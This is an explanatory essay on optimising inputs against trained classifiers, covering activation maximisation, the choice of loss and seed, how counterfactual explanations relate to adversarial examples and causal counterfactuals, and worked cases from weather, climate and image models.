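# Optimising inputs to flip a classifier's prediction, and keeping the results physically possible

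## How an input is optimised against a trained classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class. For example, it might assign a photograph to "bell pepper" or a thunderstorm to "tornado within the hour". Feature optimisation is a way of finding out what such a model has learned. The researcher keeps the trained model fixed, chooses an output (such as a tornado probability of 1) and changes the input in small steps until the model produces that output. The optimised input is a synthetic example in the same form and units as the data.

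Nothing in this search keeps the input realistic. It can turn weather data into air with more water vapour than is physically possible, and photographs into coloured static that resembles no object. Researchers have therefore modified this fairly simple search loop by adding physical laws, domain rules and learned models of the data, but the result may then mostly describe these additions rather than the classifier.

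### The classifier as a function

Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers it uses to multiply and add its inputs, layer after layer. Once training stops, the network is an ordinary mathematical function. One example is the tornado classifier that Lagerquist, McGovern and Gagne (2020) built in *Using Machine Learning and Model Interpretation and Visualization Techniques to Gain Physical Insights in Atmospheric Science*. For each storm, it takes a vertical profile of the surrounding atmosphere and a radar image of 32 by 32 by 12 grid cells. Each cell has four variables, including reflectivity, which rises with rain rate, and the rotation of the wind, so the radar image alone contains 49,152 numbers. The classifier outputs a single number, the probability that the storm will produce a tornado in the next hour.

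A classifier computes its probability from a logit, z, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. A two-class model commonly converts the logit with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) does this for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight facts about a patient. A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a logit of about 4.8 gives p = 0.992. A model with many classes has one logit for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

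*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, starts from the fact that neural networks are generally differentiable with respect to their inputs. One can therefore compute the gradient ∂p/∂X, which has one entry for every number in the input X. Each entry is the rate at which p would change if that number alone changed slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, finds all 49,152 entries in a single backward pass.

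The function accepts any 49,152 numbers. Numbers drawn at random produce static, never a storm, because neighbouring cells in a real storm resemble each other. Real data occupy only a small region, called the data manifold, of the space of conceivable inputs. Training examples all come from this region, so training does little to constrain the function elsewhere, but it still returns a probability there.

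Fleuret's lecture notes *Optimizing inputs* give an example that models men's and women's heights as normal distributions. A man 3 m tall is extremely unlikely, but a 3 m human would be far more likely to be a man than a 2 m human would. A search for the height with the highest probability of "man" would therefore go beyond the height of any man who has ever lived. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes p(class | x), the probability of the class given the input, which the classifier models, from p(x), the density of real data around that input, which it does not. An input that maximises p(class | x) can be far from any real data.

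### Moving the input instead of the weights

Optimising an input against a trained network is an older idea than deep learning. In 1986, Williams pointed out in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error* that a network involves an input, a set of weights and an output, and that one can solve for any of these given the other two. Running the model finds the output from the input and weights, and training finds the weights from the input and output. To find the input from the weights and output, Williams used almost the same algorithm as for training, but took the gradient with respect to the input.

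In a small demonstration, he trained a network to map the letters of seven short words ("can", "car", "won" and so on) to their sounds. He then fixed the weights and adjusted the input to recover the spelling from the sounds. About 50 adjustments per sound were typically enough. Where the first sounds left the vowel ambiguous, adding the final consonant made the right letter clearly the strongest candidate. *Inversion of multilayer nets* (Linden and Kindermann, 1989) developed the same kind of inversion for multilayer networks in general and proposed using it to examine them.

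*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the name "activation maximization" and applied the technique to hidden units in networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) then applied it to the class outputs of a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Olah and colleagues brought together much of the later work on images under the name "feature visualization". Atmospheric scientists mostly call it "backward optimisation", "feature optimisation" or "optimal input". All these names refer to the same operation, whether it is applied to a hidden unit or to the final prediction.

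### The loop, step by step

Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, set out the procedure for classifiers of climate maps. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Train the network, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose the target output, for example full confidence in one of two classes.
3. Create a seed, an input of the same shape as the training examples, from which the search will start.
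4. Run the network on this input and compute the loss, J, which measures how far the output is from the target.
5. Send the loss backwards through the network as far as the input layer, which yields the gradient ∂J/∂X.
6. Move the input a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 4 until the loss no longer falls.

In the illustration, the seed is all zeros, and the frozen network initially gives the target class a probability of 0.1. The loss is cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, or 2.30. One update raises the probability to 0.2 and lowers the loss to 1.61, and the loop then repeats.

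Lagerquist and colleagues write the update as

X ← X − α ∂J/∂X, with J = (p − p*)²

where p is the predicted probability, p* the wanted one (0 or 1) and α the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. By the chain rule the update becomes X ← X − 2α(p − p*) ∂p/∂X. If the target is 1, then p − p* is negative, the two minus signs cancel, and the input moves in the direction that raises p. If the target is 0, it moves the opposite way. Lagerquist and colleagues call this "basically training in reverse".

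In code, optimising an input looks even more like training. Fleuret's example takes about a dozen lines. It starts with an image of faint noise and uses Adam, a standard optimiser, to adjust it over 250 steps. The aim is to raise the "paper towel" score of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, minus a penalty on fine-grained noise. The code gives Adam only the image to adjust, where training code would give it the weights.

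The researcher chooses when to stop the search. Erhan and colleagues continued until the activation hardly rose any more. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) also mentions stopping when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. After every step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the input to the average magnitude of the real data. Without some limit on magnitude, a search can raise many scores just by making the input larger. The gradient is useless for models whose output changes in jumps, such as decision trees, so the search instead runs the model on altered inputs and keeps those that score better.

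### Logit or probability

The squared loss on the probability has an awkward property, which shows up when the classifier is already confident. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so ∂p/∂X = p(1 − p) ∂z/∂X. For a target of 0, the gradient of the loss is then

∂J/∂X = 2p · p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂X.

The hundred tornadic storms to which Lagerquist and colleagues' network gave its highest probabilities averaged 99.2%. At p = 0.992 the factor in front of the logit's gradient is about 0.016, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.25. For the same logit gradient, the first step away from a confident prediction is therefore about one-sixteenth as long as a step taken at even odds, and the input barely moves at first. The other losses in use behave differently, as the factors for a target of 0 show:

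| Predicted probability p | Squared error on p | Cross-entropy | Logit itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.992 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 |

Cross-entropy pushes hardest when the prediction is furthest from the target, and less as it gets closer. The logit gives a constant push but is unbounded, so the researcher has to decide when to stop. With one logit and a sigmoid, the gradients of cross-entropy, the logit and the squared loss all point in the same direction and differ only in length. A larger learning rate, or an optimiser like Adam that rescales its steps, makes up for much of the difference. The squared loss starts slowly but can still work; Lagerquist and colleagues used it to bring their average prediction down from 99.2% to 6.9%.

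With many classes, optimising log p instead of the logit also changes the direction of the gradient. The gradient of log p for class c is the gradient of its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits, so part of each step can go into lowering the other classes' logits. Simonyan and colleagues said they optimised the logit because one can maximise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes, without adding much that belongs to that class. They also tried optimising the probability and found the resulting pictures less clear.

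Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits, but they were less sure why. Besides the standard explanation, they suggest that the softmax function may be harder to optimise through. A reformulation meant to ease that difficulty did not seem to help, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend maximising the softmax probability, or its logarithm, to find what distinguishes a class from similar ones. They note that an image with a high "hartebeest" logit is likely to have a high "impala" logit too, because the two antelopes look alike, and the "impala" logit may even be higher. The choice between logit and probability seems to depend on whether one wants to know what the model uses as evidence for a class or what separates that class from its rivals. Flipping a prediction depends only on the gap between logits, since the predicted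 class changes exactly when another class's logit overtakes the highest one.

### Choosing the seed

The search usually starts from zeros, random noise or a real example. Zeros do not always represent an empty input. Simonyan and colleagues had centred their training images on zero, so an input of zeros represented the average image, and they added that average back to the finished picture.

According to Lagerquist and colleagues, because zeros and noise resemble no real case, a search that starts from them is freer to find something new but can also produce a very unrealistic result. They say that starting from a real storm places the search on the data manifold and encourages a realistic result, but does not guarantee that the search will stay on the manifold.

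Linden and Kindermann noted that the inversion has no unique answer and depends on the starting point. This is expected, because many different inputs can give the same output. But Erhan and colleagues started from nine random seeds for each hidden unit and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern. Toms and colleagues, using small networks (two hidden layers of eight nodes), got the same patterns from noise as from zeros. Erhan and colleagues had looked only at digits and image patches, so neither result is strong evidence about a large model on varied data. However, Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge for large image classifiers too.

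Agreement between seeds can also mislead. Toms and colleagues warn that if several distinct weather patterns lead to the same outcome, a single optimised input may blend them into one composite, without showing that they occur separately. Using real examples as seeds is one way to avoid this, because each example then gets its own optimised input. A real seed is also the usual starting point for a counterfactual, a version of a real case changed as little as possible so that the prediction flips. However, Nguyen and colleagues write that a search starting from a real photograph easily arrives at an adversarial example, such as a picture that differs only slightly from the original photograph of a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich".

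## Class extremes, counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Researchers can use the same search loop, with nearly the same code, to look for the input that a classifier scores highest, the smallest change to a real case that alters the prediction, or a changed input that the classifier gets wrong. They disagree about whether the last two are different.

### Definitions and objectives

A class extreme is an input optimised for the highest or lowest possible score, with no requirement to stay near a real example. Fleuret's "paper towel" image is one. An input optimised from a real seed can also be a class extreme, because a loss such as (p − p*)² does not penalise moving away from the seed.

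*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) formally defines both counterfactuals and adversarial examples relative to a real input x. A counterfactual is an input x′ that the classifier assigns to a different class from x, at the smallest possible distance d(x, x′). Several inputs may tie for the smallest distance. The classifier must also assign an adversarial example to a different class from x, but the example only has to lie within some tolerance ε of x, and its new class must be wrong. Adversarial examples are usually also described as keeping the true class of x. This already follows from Freiesleben's conditions if there are only two classes and the classifier got x right.

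Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the best-known objective for counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, to explain automated decisions to the people affected. In their standard example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares this objective with those of two standard attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and DeepFool. The table adds the class extreme to the comparison.

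| Request | Objective |
|---|---|
| Class extreme | maximise (or minimise) the logit z(x′) |
| Counterfactual (Wachter and colleagues) | minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), raising λ in stages |
| Adversarial example (Carlini and Wagner) | minimise c·ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′), with every input value between 0 and 1 |
| Adversarial example (DeepFool) | minimise the length of the change δ, subject to the logit of x + δ having the opposite sign |

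Here f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the target output, and ℓ is a loss that is zero or below exactly when x′ gets the wanted label. The constants λ and c set the weight of the prediction relative to the distance. Papers differ on which term λ multiplies. Pawelczyk and colleagues multiply the distance by λ, so in their version a smaller λ brings the prediction closer to the target.

The true class appears in none of the four objectives.

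### Crossing a boundary and seeking an extreme

An invented example shows how much depends on the request. Suppose a fog classifier takes two inputs, the air temperature T and the dewpoint D, both in °C. The dewpoint is the temperature to which air must cool before its water vapour starts to condense. Let the logit be

s = 2(D − T + 1).

At T = 20 and D = 18 the logit is −2 and the probability of fog is 0.12. The decision boundary, where p = 0.5, is the line D = T − 1.

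The gradient of s is −2 for temperature and +2 for dewpoint, so the shortest route to the boundary lowers T and raises D by equal amounts. DeepFool's step is −(s/‖∇s‖²)∇s, which here is (2/8) × (−2, +2) = (−0.5, +0.5) degrees. The nearest point on the boundary is therefore T = 19.5, D = 18.5, which is physically possible.

The objective of Wachter and colleagues leads to the same point. With the logit s as the output, a target of 0 and squared Euclidean distance, the minimum lies at s = −2/(1 + 8λ). The probability is 0.44 with λ = 1 and 0.49 with λ = 10. The distance term always keeps the answer slightly short of the target, which is why Wachter and colleagues keep raising λ until the prediction is close enough. Flipping the class requires a target slightly beyond the boundary.

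For the same classifier to give p = 0.99, the logit has to reach 4.6, and the nearest input that achieves this is T = 18.35, D = 19.65. This dewpoint is above the temperature, which corresponds to a relative humidity of about 108%. In real air the surplus vapour would have condensed. For saturated air, where D = T, the classifier gives p = 0.88, so every target above 0.88 requires physically impossible air. The classifier has no true class extreme, because the logit rises without limit as D − T grows. If the only constraint is that both values stay between −40 and 40 °C, the search ends at a temperature of −40 °C and a dewpoint of 40 °C.

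So crossing a boundary and seeking an extreme are different objectives, and the same classifier can produce a sensible result for the first and an absurd one for the second. The loss function can also unintentionally turn the first into the second. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability rises towards 1. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, note that it constantly encourages 100% confidence, at the expense of the other terms in the objective. In the fog example, minimising λ times the cross-entropy plus the squared distance gives T = 18.96, D = 19.04 when λ = 10, which is already just past saturation. When λ = 100, it gives T = 18.46, D = 19.54. Raising λ therefore moves the result further into physically impossible conditions, whereas raising it with the squared loss on the logit only moves the result closer to the boundary.

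Furman and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a loss that is zero once the wanted class leads every other class by a small margin. With a margin of 0.1, the fog search would stop at p = 0.55, with T = 19.45 and D = 18.55. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) also uses a loss that falls to zero once the class has flipped. In *GradCFA*, Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025) offer both kinds of loss and recommend cross-entropy for counterfactuals that should closely resemble the wanted class in terms of probability. That advice is risky if "resemble" means looking like real members of the class, because the fog input with p = 0.99 is unlike any fog that has ever formed.

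Stopping at the boundary does not guarantee a physically possible input either. If the logit were 2(D − T − 1), the boundary would lie beyond saturation. Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. They searched for the nearest input with an average predicted grade, using plain squared distance, and the search assigned students a race of 0.3 or −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6 and another's had 8.4.

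They attribute the absurd grade averages to the distance function. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changes that were large for a grade average added little to the distance. Dividing each squared difference by the standard deviation of its variable brought the two averages to 3.5 and 2.9. As a general first choice, they suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by its variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of typical spread. This distance favours changing only a few variables. If temperature varied more than dewpoint in the fog data, the nearest counterfactual would change only the temperature, giving T = 19, D = 18. "Nearest" is therefore undefined until a distance is chosen, and different choices produce different explanations of the same prediction.

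### Whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind

Suppose a classifier puts a radar image of a storm above the threshold for a tornado warning, and a search finds a change to the image that lowers the prediction below the threshold. The change is spread over all 49,152 numbers in the image and is smaller than the radar's noise everywhere. Is the changed image a counterfactual, an adversarial example, or both?

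Wachter and colleagues described adversarial perturbation as essentially "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw differences in practice. Attacks tend to make small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and Wachter and colleagues thought it at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original.

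Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two are formally equivalent but reject both of these differences. Some attacks fool the network by changing a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible change. Adversarial images can also belong to a possible world, since some have fooled networks even after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. The radar case supports this second point. The change is smaller than the noise, so the radar could have recorded the altered image while looking at the same storm. That exact pattern of noise would be extraordinarily unlikely to arise by chance, as Browne and Swift concede for photographs, so the altered image is implausible, but it is still possible.

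In their view, an explanation differs from an attack because it changes inputs that mean something to people, such as a loan applicant's income, rather than the redness of one pixel. This distinction needs some adjustment for the radar image. Each number in the image has a meaning, since it is a reflectivity or a rate of rotation at a known place, and a meteorologist could make sense of a change like "stronger rotation near the ground". But the change that the search found has no such description. The change as a whole must therefore be meaningful, which meaningful variables alone don't guarantee.

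For images, Browne and Swift hope to find that meaning inside the network. If researchers knew what its hidden units respond to, they could explain that the network labelled a picture "building" but would have labelled it "car" if its hubcap unit had been more active. Class extremes are one tool for finding out what a unit responds to. Browne and Swift admit that units with a clear meaning seem to be the exception. Olah and colleagues, for example, found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

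Freiesleben argues that meaning cannot distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because attacks also work on perfectly readable inputs. In his example, a loan applicant gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. For his main argument, he imagines a classifier that is always right. It would still have counterfactuals, because a search starting from a handwritten 3 would find the most similar image that the classifier labels 9, and that image really would show a 9. But it would have no adversarial examples, because it makes no errors, so counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same kind of object.

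This argument seems sound if one accepts error as part of the definition, and there seems little reason to call a correctly classified input an attack. But the argument is difficult to apply to the radar image, because whether the changed image is adversarial depends on what the storm does in the next hour. If the storm produces a tornado, the changed image gets the wrong forecast and is adversarial. If no tornado follows, the change has corrected a wrong forecast, and the image is only a counterfactual. Handwritten digits do not raise this problem, because anyone can see what a 3 is. Freiesleben does allow that some inputs have no true label.

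For forecasts, a better test is to compare each probability with the real chance of a tornado given such an image. Two images that differ by less than the noise must have almost the same real chance. A change in the prediction from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the class, but neither forecast has to be wrong. If the prediction goes from 0.9 to 0.1, at least one forecast is badly wrong, whether or not a tornado occurs. Judged this way, misclassification still looks like the best dividing line.

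Freiesleben's second difference, distance, is less important, as he says himself. An attacker can use any input within the tolerance, and may prefer one further past the boundary because it works more reliably. An explanation is worse if it does not use the nearest input. Suppose two changed loan applications both succeed, and the only difference is that the further one also changes the applicant's gender. Someone shown only that one would conclude that gender had mattered. However, a gradient search on a neural network can get stuck in a local minimum, so it does not guarantee the nearest input. Wachter and colleagues restart the search from several random points and keep the best result. Taken strictly, Freiesleben's definition would therefore exclude many of the counterfactuals that people use.

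Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper bounds on the gap between the solution of Wachter and colleagues and those of the two attacks, for classifiers that are linear near the input. The bounds shrink as the original score gets closer to the target, and with suitable settings the solutions coincide, as they did in the fog example. The team also tested the methods on data on income, bail decisions and credit. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the rank correlation between the changes made by Wachter's method and those made by the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97.

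They also tested a counterfactual method and an attack that both search with a generative model, which keeps the results realistic. These two agreed almost perfectly (0.98 and 1.00), but this counterfactual method agreed much less with the two ordinary attacks (0.63 to 0.70). Methods that searched in similar ways gave similar results, and it made little difference whether they were meant to explain or to attack.

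This suggests that either kind of method might well have found much the same change to the radar image, although all these tests used tables of personal data, not images. The comparison does not settle whether the changed image is adversarial, because Pawelczyk and colleagues compared where the solutions lay, and two methods can arrive at the same input whether or not its new label is correct. The objectives leave out the true class, so somebody has to check it afterwards. Freiesleben notes that attacks on image classifiers often cause misclassification by accident, because most inputs close to a photograph are unlike anything in the training data.

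### The nearest input and the causal counterfactual

"Counterfactual" has another meaning in the study of causation, where it concerns what would have happened in the world if something had been different. Wachter and colleagues state that their method needs no knowledge of causes, and they compare it to a statement about someone's beliefs. It may be true that a man trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn and would not trust her otherwise, whatever Capricorns are actually like.

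The standard formal account of causal counterfactuals is due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes and from background conditions outside the model. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through a small case with three variables:

X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃,

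where the U's are the background conditions. Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and wonders what would have happened had Y been 3. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: work out the background conditions from the observation. Here U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1.
2. Action: replace the equation for Y with Y = 3, as if someone had reached in and set it.
3. Prediction: solve the equations again. X stays at 1, because it is a cause of Y and the intervention does not affect it. Z is an effect of Y and rises to 3.

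The second step breaks one of the causal laws, since Y no longer depends on X. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every law and changes the background conditions instead, by as little as possible. Y can then reach 3 in many ways:

| Reading of "had Y been 3" | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other variables held fixed | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pearl's intervention | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, all through U₂ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
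| Backtracking, all through X | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Backtracking, half through each | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The last row is the closest if we measure the change in the background conditions by squared distance and weight each condition equally. The first row corresponds to the method of Wachter and colleagues, which changes the chosen inputs and holds the others fixed. As von Kügelgen and colleagues point out, this method neither intervenes nor backtracks. The laws allow the first row only if U₃ falls by exactly enough to cancel the effect of Y on Z.

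The choice between these readings can change what counts as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives an example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it and Billy's misses. If the closest alternative to what happened is one in which neither child throws, then "had Billy not thrown, the bottle would not have broken" is true, and his throw counts as a cause.

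In the fog example, a forecaster might wonder what would have happened had the air been half a degree cooler. Cooling alone does not change the amount of water vapour, so the dewpoint stays at 18. With T = 19.5 and D = 18, the classifier gives p = 0.27 and still forecasts no fog. The nearest input on the boundary combined the cooling with a rise in dewpoint that cooling does not cause. In both cases, p is only the classifier's forecast, which can be wrong about whether fog would actually have formed. Freiesleben likewise distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the process it models.

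Sanderson and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations let users see cause and effect in a model's predictions, and place these explanations high in Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. This is fair for the predictions themselves, since changing the input changes the output, but it does not extend to causes in the world. A loan applicant who raises her income will probably also raise her savings, and she may be five years older by then, which could count against her.

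According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, advice on what to do requires interventional counterfactuals, because an action affects other variables. They propose backtracking counterfactuals for understanding or diagnosing a prediction. Backtracking leaves the causal laws intact, so its results stay closer to the data manifold than an intervention's. It also requires less causal knowledge, since different causal structures can give the same backtracking answers. But it requires a model of how background conditions jointly produce the inputs, which a search over the classifier alone does not have.

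## What an optimised input shows about the classifier

When an optimised input contains some pattern F, researchers usually conclude that the classifier has learned F. That could mean any of three things: that F raises the score, that the classifier relies on F when it scores real data, or that F really is characteristic of the class.

Not all of these claims are true in the fog example. A dewpoint far above the temperature raises the score, but no real air has such a dewpoint. It is therefore not a sign of fog, and the classifier never relies on it when scoring real air. The direction in which the input moved is still informative, even though the point it reached is misleading.

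When a classifier has only two inputs, anyone can check this by looking at the formula. That doesn't work with thousands of inputs, so researchers have mostly judged optimised inputs against what they already knew about the subject.

### El Niño and seasonal forecasts

Toms and colleagues deliberately began with a problem whose answer climate scientists know. During El Niño the surface of the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, and during La Niña it is unusually cool. They trained one of their small networks to tell the two apart from global maps of monthly sea-surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from the average. The network classified all 654 training months and all 168 test months correctly. They then optimised an input for El Niño, starting from zeros. In the tropical Pacific, it closely matched the average of the observed El Niño months in both shape and strength. Elsewhere,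 such as in the Atlantic, some anomalies differed from the observed ones in size or sign.

This is good evidence that warmth in the tropical Pacific raises the El Niño score, but weaker evidence about what the network relies on. The label depends only on the average anomaly in one box of the east-central tropical Pacific, so a network could ignore everything outside the box and still classify nearly every month correctly. The optimised map, however, shows a much wider pattern. The surrounding ocean tends to warm and cool with the box, and Toms and colleagues also trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which spreads the weights over many cells.

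There is also a mathematical reason to expect the match. A search that starts from zeros adds up gradients, and each gradient is a weighted sum of the network's first-layer weights. These weights form eight maps, one for each node in the first hidden layer, so the optimised input can only be a mixture of those eight maps. During training, every update adds multiples of the training maps to the eight maps, and the penalty shrinks their random starting values. The optimised input is therefore close to a weighted sum of real months. If El Niño months mostly have positive coefficients in that sum and La Niña months negative ones, the optimised input will look like El Niño, much as a simple average of the El Niño months would.

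Toms and colleagues compared the network with linear regression, which got only 81.5% of the months right but produced a map that resembled the optimised input. They infer that the network's nonlinearity matters and probably affects how it handles individual events. If so, the optimised input doesn't show what makes the network better than regression. The inference about nonlinearity is doubtful, though, because the box average is a linear function of the map, and a better-chosen linear model might have done as well.

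In their harder example, the answer was not known in advance. The network took a map of sea-surface temperatures north of 20°S and predicted whether a location near the west coast of North America would be warmer or cooler than average about two months later. It was right 67% of the time. The input optimised for a warm forecast had its main features in the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific, both of which earlier studies had linked to temperatures at that location.

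Toms and colleagues then varied the time lag between the ocean map and the temperatures being predicted. In the optimised inputs, the tropical Pacific was most prominent for forecasts up to 180 days ahead. The North Pacific was most prominent when the map and temperatures came from the same period, whereas linear regression still highlighted the tropical Pacific. The network was slightly more accurate than regression at every lag, and earlier research had found that the North Pacific affects western North America separately from the tropics. This seems more impressive than the El Niño result, because the optimised inputs changed with the lag in a way that regression missed. But the inputs were optimised to give complete confidence in a network that was wrong a third of the time, so the optimised map does not show that such an ocean guarantees a warm season.

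### Synthetic storms

*Making the Black Box More Transparent* (McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2019) presents an optimised hailstorm from a network that Gagne and colleagues had trained on simulated thunderstorms. The network receives the temperature, dewpoint, two wind components and height at the 850, 700 and 500 hPa pressure surfaces, which are very roughly 1.5, 3 and 5.5 km up. It predicts whether the storm will produce hail at least 25 mm across. The hail sizes also come from the simulation, so the network learns what makes hail in the simulation, which may differ from what makes it in the atmosphere.

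The search started from zeros and raised the probability of large hail. In the resulting storm, the air at the two lower levels is warmer and moister than average, and converging winds carry it into the storm. In the inflow region the wind turns clockwise with height, which favours a type of supercell, a long-lived rotating storm. The 850 hPa surface is above its average height, and the two upper surfaces are below theirs. McGovern and colleagues associate this with temperatures that fall quickly with height, and therefore with instability and a stronger updraught.

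Each of these features makes sense to a meteorologist, but they do not all fit together. The thickness of the layer between two pressure surfaces is approximately proportional to its average temperature. Raising the 850 hPa surface and lowering the 700 hPa one makes the layer thinner, which requires colder air, yet the optimised storm is warmer than average at both levels. These anomalies are very hard to reconcile wherever they overlap. Someone who interprets the variables one at a time can easily miss this. The separate findings, such as low-level warmth and moisture raising the hail score, may still be correct even if the whole storm could not exist.

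McGovern and colleagues also optimised real storms against a tornado classifier, without physical constraints. They lowered the predicted probabilities for the hundred highest-scoring tornadic storms from near one to near zero, and raised those for the hundred tornadic storms that the network had missed most badly from near zero to near one. The search changed low-level reflectivity by up to 40 dBZ, which is a factor of 10,000 because the scale is logarithmic. It also changed the spectrum width, a measure of how much the wind varies within one radar cell, by up to 4 m/s. McGovern and colleagues warn that the output is not necessarily realistic and suggest adding physical constraints, as Lagerquist and colleagues later did.

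The search changed rotation much less, by about 0.001 per second. In the missed storms, rotation peaked at 0.0005 to 0.001 per second, about a tenth of the peak in the storms with the highest probabilities. The optimised storms therefore reached a probability near one with far less rotation than real storms with similar probabilities. Taken alone, this suggests the network depends little on rotation.

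In another test in the same paper, McGovern and colleagues shuffled one variable at a time among real storms and measured how much the network's skill fell. Here, by contrast, rotation was one of the most important radar variables, along with reflectivity. The two results can both be right, because shuffling measures what the network relies on among real storms, whereas the search may have reached a high score through a combination of features that real storms do not have. The classifier may therefore still use a pattern that is missing from an optimised input.

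### Dumbbells with arms

Optimised inputs are perhaps most useful when they contain something that should not be there. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for the "dumbbell" class of an image classifier at Google. The resulting dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

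The search was also constrained to produce images statistically similar to natural ones, for example by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. This constraint contains no information about arms, so the arms almost certainly came from the network. Photographs with high dumbbell scores would have been weaker evidence, because they would often show arms even if the arms had no effect on the score.

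*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) claims that optimisation separates what causes a network's behaviour from what merely correlates with those causes. In the dumbbell example, this is true only of what causes the network's score. Arms raise the dumbbell score, although in the world they merely accompany dumbbells. The images also don't show how much the arms matter, since the network might or might not recognise a dumbbell on a rack. Testing it on photographs of dumbbells without people would settle this, but Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test.

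*Probing the Probes* (2025) includes a comparison that the dumbbell case lacked. It examines concept activation vectors, directions in a network's internal activations that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse". The study obtained these vectors in two ways, with a classifier and with segmentation, which separates an object from its background, and then optimised images to match each vector. The images for the classifier-based vectors contained more background, such as water around boats, roads under cars and grass or hay around horses. Because the concepts were the same, the extra background is probably due to how the vectors were made. Without the segmentation-based images, it would be hard to judge whether the boat images contained more water than expected.

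This kind of reading requires a viewer who can recognise what is in the image, which is harder in specialist fields. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, optimised images for a classifier that sorts microscope images of bowel tissue into nine classes. Four pathologists labelled both real and optimised images. Their agreement fell from 0.75 on real images to 0.31 on optimised ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tissues with a distinctive structure remained recognisable. In a separate task with eleven cancer types, similar cancers, such as those of the colon and rectum, were harder to tell apart in both optimised and real images.

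Agreement can be low even when the classifier has learned valid features. It may use textures that pathologists ignore, or the optimised image may render a sensible feature badly. Recognising a pattern in an optimised image therefore provides some evidence about the classifier, but failing to recognise one provides very little. Gustav and colleagues caution against treating the images as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides.

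### One optimum for several kinds of example

Some El Niño events are warmest in the eastern Pacific and others in the central Pacific. Toms and colleagues' network classified both kinds correctly, but the optimised input was a single map that did not distinguish between them. Warmth in either region raises the score, and the objective does not penalise a map that shows both at once. The optimised map alone therefore cannot show whether the network had learned one broad pattern or two narrower ones.

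Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied the same problem in a photograph classifier. A bell pepper, for example, can be red, green or yellow, whole or cut, alone or in a pile. They suspected that in an ordinary search, different parts of the image come to resemble different kinds of pepper, which would explain the odd colours and disconnected fragments. To address this, they sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters by the network's internal activations. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and used each average as the seed for one search.

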